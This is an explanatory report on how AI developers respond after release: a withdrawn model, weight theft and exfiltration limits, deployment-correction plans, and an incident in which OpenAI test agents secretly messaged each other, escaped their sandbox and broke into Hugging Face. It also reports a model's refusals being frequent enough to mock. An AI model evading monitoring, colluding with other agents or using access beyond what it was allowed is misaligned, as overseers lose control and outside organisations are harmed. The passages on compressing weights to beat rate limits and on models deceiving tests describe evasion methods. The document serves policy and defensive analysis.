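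Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. By the evening of Sunday 14 June, more than 40 people had signed, including the head of the security company Sophos and a security researcher at Nvidia. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and she acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not. They had therefore judged the risk largely from her account and Anthropic's, plus their own experience with similar models.

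The letter's two main claims are also in tension. If GPT-5.5 and older Claude models could do everything that Amazon had made Fable 5 do, defenders could use those models too, and losing Fable 5 hurt them less. Many couldn't have used Fable 5 for much security work anyway. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the model's refusals were so frequent that they became a joke among security workers on launch day.

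Losing Mythos 5 was probably the more serious harm. It was the version meant for finding and repairing flaws, its users were vetted, and even the first to regain access went two weeks without it. Scientific American quotes Peter Swire, a scholar of privacy and security law, as arguing that banks and other critical infrastructure should be scanning their systems with the best AI, and that the United States harms its own security if its allies can't do so. Some harm seems likely, but Moussouris's phrase "kneecapping our defenses" is strong given that nobody has published an estimate of how many flaws went unrepaired in those two weeks.

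Some critics did not object to the government having this power. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting advanced models may sometimes be justified, but that they need a transparent process with consistent rules. Anthropic took much the same position on the night of the order.

Moussouris remained critical after the models returned. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the new classifier interferes with debugging, which is much of defenders' daily work. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they must accept the blocks or answers from a weaker model. She also expects other American developers to make their safeguards oversensitive because they fear a similar order. The shutdown ended in less than three weeks, but the extra blocks will remain until Anthropic refines the classifier.

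Other developers were affected before the end of June. According to Wingrove and Metz, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. That would slow the next response, because a company that fears losing its product has a reason to keep quiet about a jailbreak until it has a fix.

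Customers abroad learned that they could lose access to a model overnight for reasons that had nothing to do with them. A British member of parliament, Al Carns, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline, and politicians in France called for AI that other countries can't switch off, as Nolan reports. The US government was meanwhile running a programme to sell American AI systems to its allies, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few of these customers can have depended on it heavily. If a similar order applied to a model that hospitals had used for a year, they would have much less time than they needed to find a replacement.

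## When model weights leak or are stolen

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because every copy of the model ran on its own servers or its partners'. Nobody can withdraw a stolen copy of the weights. A thief can duplicate the file as soon as it arrives and run it on any sufficiently powerful hardware, so the developer has to stop the theft before the transfer finishes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole, so even a developer that cuts the connection when 90% of the weights have been transferred has probably prevented most of the harm.

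### How long the copying takes

The time available depends on two numbers:

copying time = file size / transfer rate

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, which a data centre can easily manage, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits a second.

In the earlier example, Developer A needed six hours just to hear about a jailbreak, so it could not stop a theft in 27 minutes unless the connection shut off automatically. With 18.5 days, even Developer B's 72-hour response would be fast enough if it noticed the theft as quickly as it noticed the jailbreak. That assumption is optimistic because thieves try to avoid detection.

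Brown and colleagues model this by assuming the developer has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day. The chance that the thief finishes undetected is then (1 − p)^T, where T is the copying time in days. If p is 5%, a thief who needs 18.5 days succeeds 39% of the time, while one who needs 200 days succeeds less than once in 25,000 attempts. Slowing the thief down therefore helps a great deal, but only if the developer is monitoring for theft.

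### Limiting the data that leaves

The transfer rate is the part of the formula that a developer can control. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and a sudden rise in outgoing traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic called these controls preliminary. It hopes to eventually set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to finish copying the weights before being caught. An advantage of this approach is that it works regardless of how the thief got in.

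A limit on outgoing data also has to leave room for the answers sent to customers. Brown and colleagues assume that the average user of a text service receives 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A limit of 10 megabits a second allows 108 gigabytes a day, enough for 3.6 million such users if they spread their use evenly. A service with 100 million daily users would have to send out 3 terabytes a day, more than the entire model in the example. Sending images, speech or video would take far more data.

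Developers can tighten the limit by compressing the answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that text generally compresses better than weights do, so compression helps the defender more than the attacker. It also suggests having a weaker model write the full answers for users, while the most capable model sends it only a few bits of help at a time.

Security experts disagree about how well rate limits work. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a report on securing weights. Some thought rate limits were extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

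### What gets around the limits

A thief can shrink the file before taking it. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but those versions have to stay fast, while a thief can accept one that needs repair before it works. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), then repaired it with about 0.01% as much data as the original training used. The repaired model lost only 1.6% accuracy on a general-knowledge test. They report 16-fold compression, though their figure of 1.15 bits per parameter implies about 14-fold if the original used 16 bits.

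| Size of the file | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 125 gigabytes (16 times smaller) | 100 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 20 gigabytes (100 times smaller) | 16 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours |

With 16-fold compression, the thief at 10 megabits a second would finish undetected 94% of the time instead of 39%. The evidence for large models is weaker. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well a repaired model performed. A thief also gains less from compression if the developer already stores the weights in compressed form.

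A thief can copy a model's weights slowly enough to blend in with ordinary traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced each answer, since hiding data in the answers changes them. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for hiding data. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, the theft would take over 200 days instead of one, and by then the model might be out of date. But if the thief could first compress the weights 16-fold, the theft would take only about 12 or 13 days. The paper also gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a difference that would matter to the staff checking the alarms.

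At the other extreme, Rinberg and colleagues consider a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the model from each. If the weights total 2 terabytes, each server sends 200 megabytes, which takes under three minutes even at 10 megabits a second. A limit therefore has to cover the whole data centre.

Limits on network traffic don't stop an employee from leaving with a storage drive, and they don't protect weights kept somewhere else. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, though this is becoming less common. Anthropic requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and the permission expires automatically. But the employees best placed to steal the weights are those who have, or can request, access to the systems that process them, and Anthropic's 2025 standard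 doesn't aim to stop these people, whom it calls "sophisticated insiders".

A developer can lose valuable things without anyone copying the weights. In distillation, a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that could have made distillation cheaper by letting researchers move a model's recorded reasoning into another model. No weights were stolen, and Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the original. Know-how is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on some research ideas in a short conversation, so defenders lose the advantage that the large size of the weights gives them.

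### Security levels and company promises

In a 2024 report, RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
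| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026, but that doesn't mean any data centre meets it.

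METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that 11 promise some protection for weights. The promises differ a lot. xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated thief without state backing. Microsoft expected that its most dangerous future models would probably need physical limits on bandwidth. California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights.

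Few companies promise to protect their model weights against a capable state. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as its 2025 standard. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if others don't. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Meanwhile, Anthropic has started research projects on unusually strong security.

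Google DeepMind raised its security standard in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, explains that models with dangerous misuse capabilities now call for "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's SL2. But the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets it accept a lower level if that level matches the security others apply to similar models.

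This argument has some logic. A thief who wants a certain capability will go to the developer that protects it least, so one company's extra security does less good if its competitors are easy targets. But if every company measures itself against the others, none of them has to improve. Scoring a jailbreak against competitors' jailbroken models creates the same problem. The argument is also weakest for the developer with the most capable model, because a thief can't get an equivalent anywhere else.

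### What happens to the safeguards

Stolen weights, like openly released ones, come with only one safeguard, the model's trained refusals, and a thief can train those away. Google DeepMind (2025) warns that access to the weights makes it possible to remove "most safeguards". Anthropic thinks safeguards are probably so easy to remove that a model with public weights might never pass the safeguard tests Anthropic requires for its more dangerous models.

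Refusals alone are weak protection even if the thief doesn't retrain the model, as FAR.AI showed by quickly jailbreaking DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Such a jailbreak keeps working on a stolen copy because the developer can't patch it, and the developer has no record of what the thief asks.

Running the model is also far cheaper than training it. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and a cost of less than half a cent to generate about 750 words. A thief would still need suitable hardware and some knowledge of the model's architecture, which RAND thinks they might work out from the weights.

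### What a developer can still do

The developer first needs to find out what the thief has. Brown and colleagues tested three defences for weights and favoured a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies where a copy came from. They found it inexpensive and fairly hard to remove. If a developer gave each partner a differently marked copy, it might also learn whose copy had leaked. But the developer needs the leaked file to read the mark, and won't have it if the thief keeps it private. It would then have to work out from its logs how much data left its systems and whether that was enough for a complete model.

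If the file appears online, the developer can ask websites to remove it. Meta tried this in 2023, after sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within two weeks of the launch, somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that were helping people get the model. The requests may have made LLaMA slightly harder to find, but the files kept circulating on file-sharing networks, where no single company could delete them.

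In January 2024, somebody posted a model that Mistral, a French developer, had given to early customers. Mistral made little effort to contain the leak. Its chief executive confirmed within days that a customer's employee had leaked the model, and jokingly suggested that the person who posted it might credit Mistral. RAND cites this leak and one other, and concludes that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had been "irreversibly leaked".

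Both leaks began with people who had received the weights legitimately, so limits on the developers' outgoing data wouldn't have prevented either. People learned of the leaks because somebody posted the files. A spy agency would keep its copy secret, and RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. It is therefore unclear whether anyone stole a leading developer's weights in 2025 or 2026, and a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that nobody did.

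A takedown request is useless against a private copy, but a warning can still help. Governments can look for the thief, and likely targets can watch for attacks or take exposed systems offline. These precautions take time, so the developer should probably warn both once a complete theft looks likely, even before it can prove one. A false alarm would mostly cause embarrassment and some wasted work, though a developer that fears another order like the one in June may hesitate.

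The developer also has to protect its hosted service, because a thief can test attacks on the stolen copy without being detected and then use the best ones on the service. If the thief also took the classifiers, they can test attacks against nearly the whole system. Replacing the classifiers would make some of those attacks ineffective, but this can take days. Changing the model's refusals takes longer, and the next model may have the same weaknesses.

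If a stolen model is good at cyberattacks, the most useful response may be to fix the flaws it could exploit. The developer has the same model as the thief and can use it to find and report those flaws. But the thief needs only one unpatched flaw, and as PHP2Shell showed, a patch can take months to arrive and longer to reach every system. This work protects people much better if it starts before the theft, as it did with Project Glasswing.

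### How a leak differs from an open release

A developer that deliberately publishes its weights can't recall them either. RAND points out that guarding any particular copy has no value once the weights are public. DeepSeek was in this position when an attacker used one of its models in the PaperCut campaign.

A leak differs from a planned open release mainly in what the developer can do beforehand. Before an open release, the developer can test the model with its refusals removed, warn the makers of vulnerable software, and decide not to publish if the results are bad. Google DeepMind's framework allows an open release when the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks, but nobody makes that judgement before a theft. The developer may have considered a hosted model safe only because of its classifiers and account controls, so a leak can release a model that the developer would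 have refused to publish.

An open release also gives defenders the model at the same time as attackers, whereas a secret theft gives it only to the thief. The thief keeps that advantage until defenders get something equally capable or the developer starts publishing its models, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023. After a leak, publishing the weights could therefore make sense if the files are already easy to download. But if only one group has them, publishing would give the model to every other attacker as well, and giving vetted defenders access to the hosted version would provide most of the same benefit.

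## When a released model proves more dangerous than its tests showed

A model can turn out to have a dangerous ability that its developer's tests missed, even if nobody steals or jailbreaks it. Blocking a single prompt won't help much. The developer has to find out how far the ability extends and whether the safeguards it chose for a weaker model are still good enough, while customers keep using the model.

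### How a capability comes to light late

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) distinguishes dangers that testing missed from dangers that arise because people improve a model after its release.

Tests can easily miss an ability that rarely works. If a model completes a dangerous task once in every 2,000 attempts, a developer that makes 500 attempts has a 78% chance of seeing no success. If users then make a million attempts, they should succeed about 500 times. Users may also find better prompts than the testers did, which can make an unreliable ability practical. Other dangers appear only when the model interacts with systems that the developer left out of its tests. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

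After release, people connect a model to new tools, train it further and write software that lets it work on long tasks as an agent. These improvements can arrive much faster than a new base model, which takes months to develop. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company lets its customers send more prompts per hour without changing the model itself. Agent software that used to stall several minutes into each hour becomes practical, and somebody uses it to destabilise a small country's government.

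Many agents working together can also do things that none of them could do alone. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It meant most of the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and some eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents achieved far more by sharing discoveries than any one of them might have alone. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among them.

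Sharing discoveries can make a group of agents much more likely to succeed at a break-in. Suppose a break-in takes three separate discoveries, and an agent has a 5% chance of making each one. An agent working alone makes all three about once in 8,000 tries. If a hundred agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 1%, but if they share every discovery, it rises to about 98%. A developer that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate what a customer can do with a hundred of them working together.

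### What companies promise to retest

Regular retesting should catch some of these changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to score the policies in which 12 companies explain how they test for and control severe risks. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Only Anthropic had committed to retest its models both at fixed intervals and after a set increase in computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold, and Microsoft promised to test at least every six months. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on scheduled retesting, which means they had made little or no commitment to it. Seven scored that low on whether their tests allow for later improvements, such as further training or new tools,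 and nine did on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't anticipated.

Even with regular tests, developers find problems slowly. If a new ability appears at a random moment between tests that are six months apart, the next test is three months away on average. With Naver's schedule, it is about six weeks away. Attackers can do a lot of damage within hours, as the PaperCut campaign showed, so a developer can't rely on scheduled tests to warn it in time. Developers would do better to retest whenever something relevant changes, such as when they give the model a new tool or raise a usage limit, and to watch for misuse between tests.

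The frameworks are much clearer about whether to release a model than about when to take it back. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide on development and release. On stopping when safeguards prove inadequate, no company scored above 50%, and only four reached it:

| Company | Commitment in its framework, as of December 2025 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Halt further development at the most dangerous capability level | No mention of withdrawing a released model |
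| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models, and withdraw a model as a last resort | Softer wording for released models, such as acting "promptly" to reduce risk |
| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model "uniquely" enables the harm |
| xAI | Possibly shut the system down for a time | The company "may" do so, if it finds the risk "unjustifiable" |

These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, which also helped to design the standard they applied. A company could reasonably object that this standard comes from much older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their frameworks, so some details are out of date. But these caveats do not easily explain the low scores, since a company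 that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54%. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that many of these measures are voluntary, and cites research finding that companies kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently.

### A response plan from 2023

*Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, came out in September 2023, when most public work on the subject dealt with testing before release. It was probably the first full plan for what a developer should do when that testing falls short. Its four stages are based on a US government guide to handling computer security incidents.

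In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for responding and decides who may act. During monitoring, it gathers evidence from retests, logs, users' complaints and the news, and staff separate real incidents from false alarms. During execution, the developer first contains the problem, perhaps by suspending an account or narrowing access, then repairs the cause, which can take much longer. In the follow-up stage, the developer decides, ideally with outside reviewers, whether the model can safely return, and works out why the earlier checks failed.

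For containment, the plan offers a range of restrictions that a developer can combine:

| Restriction | Examples |
|---|---|
| On users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones |
| On frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
| On capabilities | Filter answers, shorten the model's working memory, stop customers from training it further, limit how independently it can act |
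| On uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing and other tools, offer only narrower versions |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, destroy it, or keep it offline until an independent review approves its return |

If somebody used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the plan would have the developer call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to customers whose work is critical to safety, and move everyone else to the previous generation until the problem is fixed. The rollback helps only if the older model lacks the same ability.

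Most of the paper's advice concerns preparation, because it can save a developer the most time later. The paper recommends putting one team in charge, probably a round-the-clock security centre. The response plan should specify which restrictions take effect automatically and which need a person's approval. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's practice of letting any production-line worker stop the line, though they leave each company to decide how widely to share that power. Contracts should allow the developer to restrict a model without breaching a service guarantee, since otherwise it will be under pressure to restore the model too soon. Customers such as emergency services need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

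Another invented scenario shows how this advice might be applied. At 1 a.m., a model starts giving strange answers to about 15% of requests, and an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users. By 5 a.m., the security team concludes that someone is hacking the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The staff learn only afterwards that the model itself was doing the hacking, trying to get more computing power for a user's task.

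The plan doesn't cover open-weight models and gives no response times in hours. It also relies on companies to act against their commercial interests, because customers who lose a model may move to a less cautious competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become more reluctant to withdraw models as customers built more products on them.

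### Which parts companies have adopted

Developers have adopted many of the tools in this plan, but much less of the preparation, at least in public. They routinely ban accounts, filter answers and limit how much people can use a model. The responses to GPT-4o, Grok and Fable 5 included a rollback, a partial shutdown and a full withdrawal. Restricting a model to approved users has also become more common. Mythos 5 has been restricted from the start, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned a similar restriction for Astra, which had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI would release the model widely but at first give only trusted testers its strongest cyber abilities. Starting with restricted access is a good approach because a developer can widen access much more easily than take it away.

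*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the advice to set thresholds beforehand and monitor continuously. Few companies have published anything so specific. Stelling and colleagues looked for emergency escalation plans and gave their highest score to the chipmaker NVIDIA, which commits to regular safety drills. Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, described procedures for responding to incidents. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere all scored 10% or less. A company might keep a detailed plan private for security reasons, but then outsiders can't tell whether it would work.

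OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident includes a plan to centralise the company's incident response, almost three years after *Deployment corrections* recommended doing so.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, took part. Both ran with reduced safeguards so OpenAI could measure their full abilities. The case is therefore only a partial example of a released model proving too dangerous, but it is the best-documented case of a developer discovering late what its models could do.

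| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
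| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using that family of research models |
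| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

OpenAI moved quickly after the alert. It found the connection with Hugging Face in about a day and told the public about a day later. But the agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face six days before the alert, so a faster response could not have prevented the break-in. It could only have limited the damage to OpenAI's own systems, which the agents were still attacking.

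OpenAI missed better chances earlier. Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have prevented the break-in two weeks later. The security team responded on 5 July, but treated the problem mainly as a software flaw. Staff removed exposed passwords, blocked the vulnerable route and rebuilt the system, then restarted the tests with models that were still inclined to look for a way out. The agents found another one within about a day. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response didn't know that agents had been exchanging messages, or didn't see why it mattered, although another team had noticed it in May. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. That is easier to see in hindsight, because a busy security team gets many odd alerts that come to nothing.

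A response that depends on people would also have struggled once the break-in began. The agents went from controlling a single part of one Hugging Face server to administering several of the company's computing clusters in under 13 hours. Starting on a Saturday, they could have done most of the damage before a team returned on Monday. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe, though outsiders can't easily check this. It has also promised far more automatic monitoring of its models' reasoning, which makes sense whether or not the safeguards would have worked.

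OpenAI disclosed the details in stages. Fortune (2026) reports that the company took another week to name the software its agents had exploited to reach the internet, by which time the software's maker had confirmed a fix. The full technical report followed on 26 August. Hugging Face needed to know at once which passwords the agents had taken, but the public could wait for technical details that might have helped other attackers.

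### When the law requires a report

Several laws require AI developers or software makers to report serious incidents to the authorities. All of them already apply except New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious incident involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
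| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident at a large developer | 72 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident, in a digital product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act has required these reports since September 2026. It covers software and devices sold in the EU, so it probably applies to an app that a developer distributes but not to every model that people use over the internet.

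None of these deadlines requires a fix, so a developer could report a dangerous model on time and leave it running. The Cyber Resilience Act will separately require manufacturers to repair flaws "without delay" from December 2027, but it doesn't set a deadline in days.

Slow detection doesn't break a reporting deadline either, because the deadline generally runs from when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI announced its involvement in the Hugging Face break-in a day after making the connection. A report to the EU on the day of the announcement would have been well within the five-day limit for a cybersecurity breach, even though the first warning signs had appeared almost eight weeks earlier.

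Discovering a dangerous ability may not count as an incident. California's definition mostly requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and the risk of catastrophe clearly rises. A developer whose own retest shows that a released model can help with a biological weapon might therefore have no incident to report to the state. The EU code comes closer to covering this case, because a company that signs it agrees to update its risk report to the EU's AI Office if it learns something that undermines its reasons for considering the model safe.

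SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. In principle, a company that promised to withdraw a dangerous model within a day could be fined for taking a week. But it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, and the threat of fines gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

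### Telling the government first

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability before release has more choice about whom to tell and when. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them separately, "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed, and they are not an immediate threat to the public.

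The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the public learned of the problem in pieces. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a different result, a theoretical attack on encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA) called for a faster move to those standards, citing private reports from AI companies. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers nevertheless expected attacks to improve.

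People were understandably confused, because within three days they had heard that AI had found a weakness in the new standards and that they should adopt those standards immediately. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, while shares in security companies rose. The joint statement on Saturday finally explained that the two discoveries were unrelated and that the secret one did not affect the new standards.

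In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) blames the lack of detail for a week of increasingly dire speculation. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them or only make them somewhat less secure. An organisation that uses several kinds of encryption therefore can't tell which to replace first.

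Still, the companies had good reason to withhold the details. Two research groups had found weaknesses independently, so others probably can too, especially if they know which algorithm to study. Madhavapeddy's agents needed only a rough description to exploit a software bug. Even the NSA's warning may have helped attackers a little, since it revealed that there was something to find. But the authorities could hardly ask everyone to replace their encryption early without giving a reason, and much of the confusion came from poor coordination rather than secrecy. The companies and the government could have explained on Wednesday that the two discoveries were unrelated, without naming any algorithm.

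Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies can make these changes on their own servers, but the changes don't affect other developers' models. The lasting remedy is to replace the cryptography, which is slow. Both companies had expected converting their own systems to take several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027 and to convert the critical systems earlier.

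No outsider can tell how quickly the companies responded, because they are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries. Anthropic says only that both reported the weaknesses "promptly".

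## What a response after release cannot undo

A developer could block every jailbreak within an hour of hearing about it and still fail to prevent serious harm. Attackers keep whatever the model has already given them, and some will have used the jailbreak before anyone notices it. Within months, they can usually get similar help from a model with weaker safeguards or none. The usual reply is that serious misuse mostly takes many steps, so cutting off access partway still prevents a lot of it. Which view is right depends on the kind of harm, and where a fast fix can't help, the developer has to act before release.

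### What attackers keep

An exploit that a model has written is an ordinary file on the attacker's computer. The developer can suspend the account and retrain the classifier, but the attacker still has the file and can use it, sell it or post it online.

An exploit that a model has already written keeps working on each system until the owner installs a patch. The developer can limit the damage by searching its logs for exploits the model has written and warning the makers of the affected software. But at the usual pace of repairs, about half of the affected organisations would still not have patched their systems six weeks later. Instructions for a biological or chemical weapon are worse, because no patch makes them useless. Governments can stockpile treatments or make ingredients harder to buy, but that may take years.

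A response also cannot prevent harm that occurs before the developer detects the problem. In the earlier example, Developer B hears about a jailbreak at hour 40, after misuse has been growing for 34 hours. If it could then confirm the problem, build a fix and deliver it to every user instantly, it would prevent about 660 of the 766 successes that its 72-hour response allows, but the other 106 would already have happened. Developer B could prevent those only by noticing the jailbreak sooner or by making the model harder to jailbreak.

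Even quick detection may not be enough to stop a cyberattack, because an attacker as fast as the one who exploited PaperCut can break in before a new classifier is ready.

### How soon other models catch up

Even a perfect fix covers only one company's model. Its value depends on how long attackers must wait for an equally capable model they can run without safeguards, and several groups have tried to measure that delay.

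*Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects the group's estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. The basic method is to take the best open-weight model's test score and find when the best hosted models first reached it. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a similar comparison by AISI. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of test questions, eight of them private.

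| Abilities tested | Lag of open-weight models | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Mixed, public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Mixed, private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

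The longer lag on private questions suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because their developers train them on similar material. The true lag in cyber abilities could therefore be somewhat longer than six or seven months. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job, even if it doesn't equal the best one on every test, so it would be unwise to plan on a lag of more than about half a year.

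The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this kind of interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that only a few well-funded companies can build a new capability at first, but the cost falls until many others can too. Stopping the spread for good would require ever more intrusive controls. Toner would rather use the time before a capability spreads to prepare, for example by strengthening the systems attackers are likely to target.

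The buffer before downloadable models match a capability starts when that capability first appears, not when somebody reports a jailbreak. If the buffer is six months and somebody reports a jailbreak three months after release, even an instant fix protects people for only about three more months. After that, an attacker can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

Six months is enough time for most organisations to install an existing patch, but not to replace widely used cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected that replacement to take several years in their own systems alone.

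### Why cutting off access still helps

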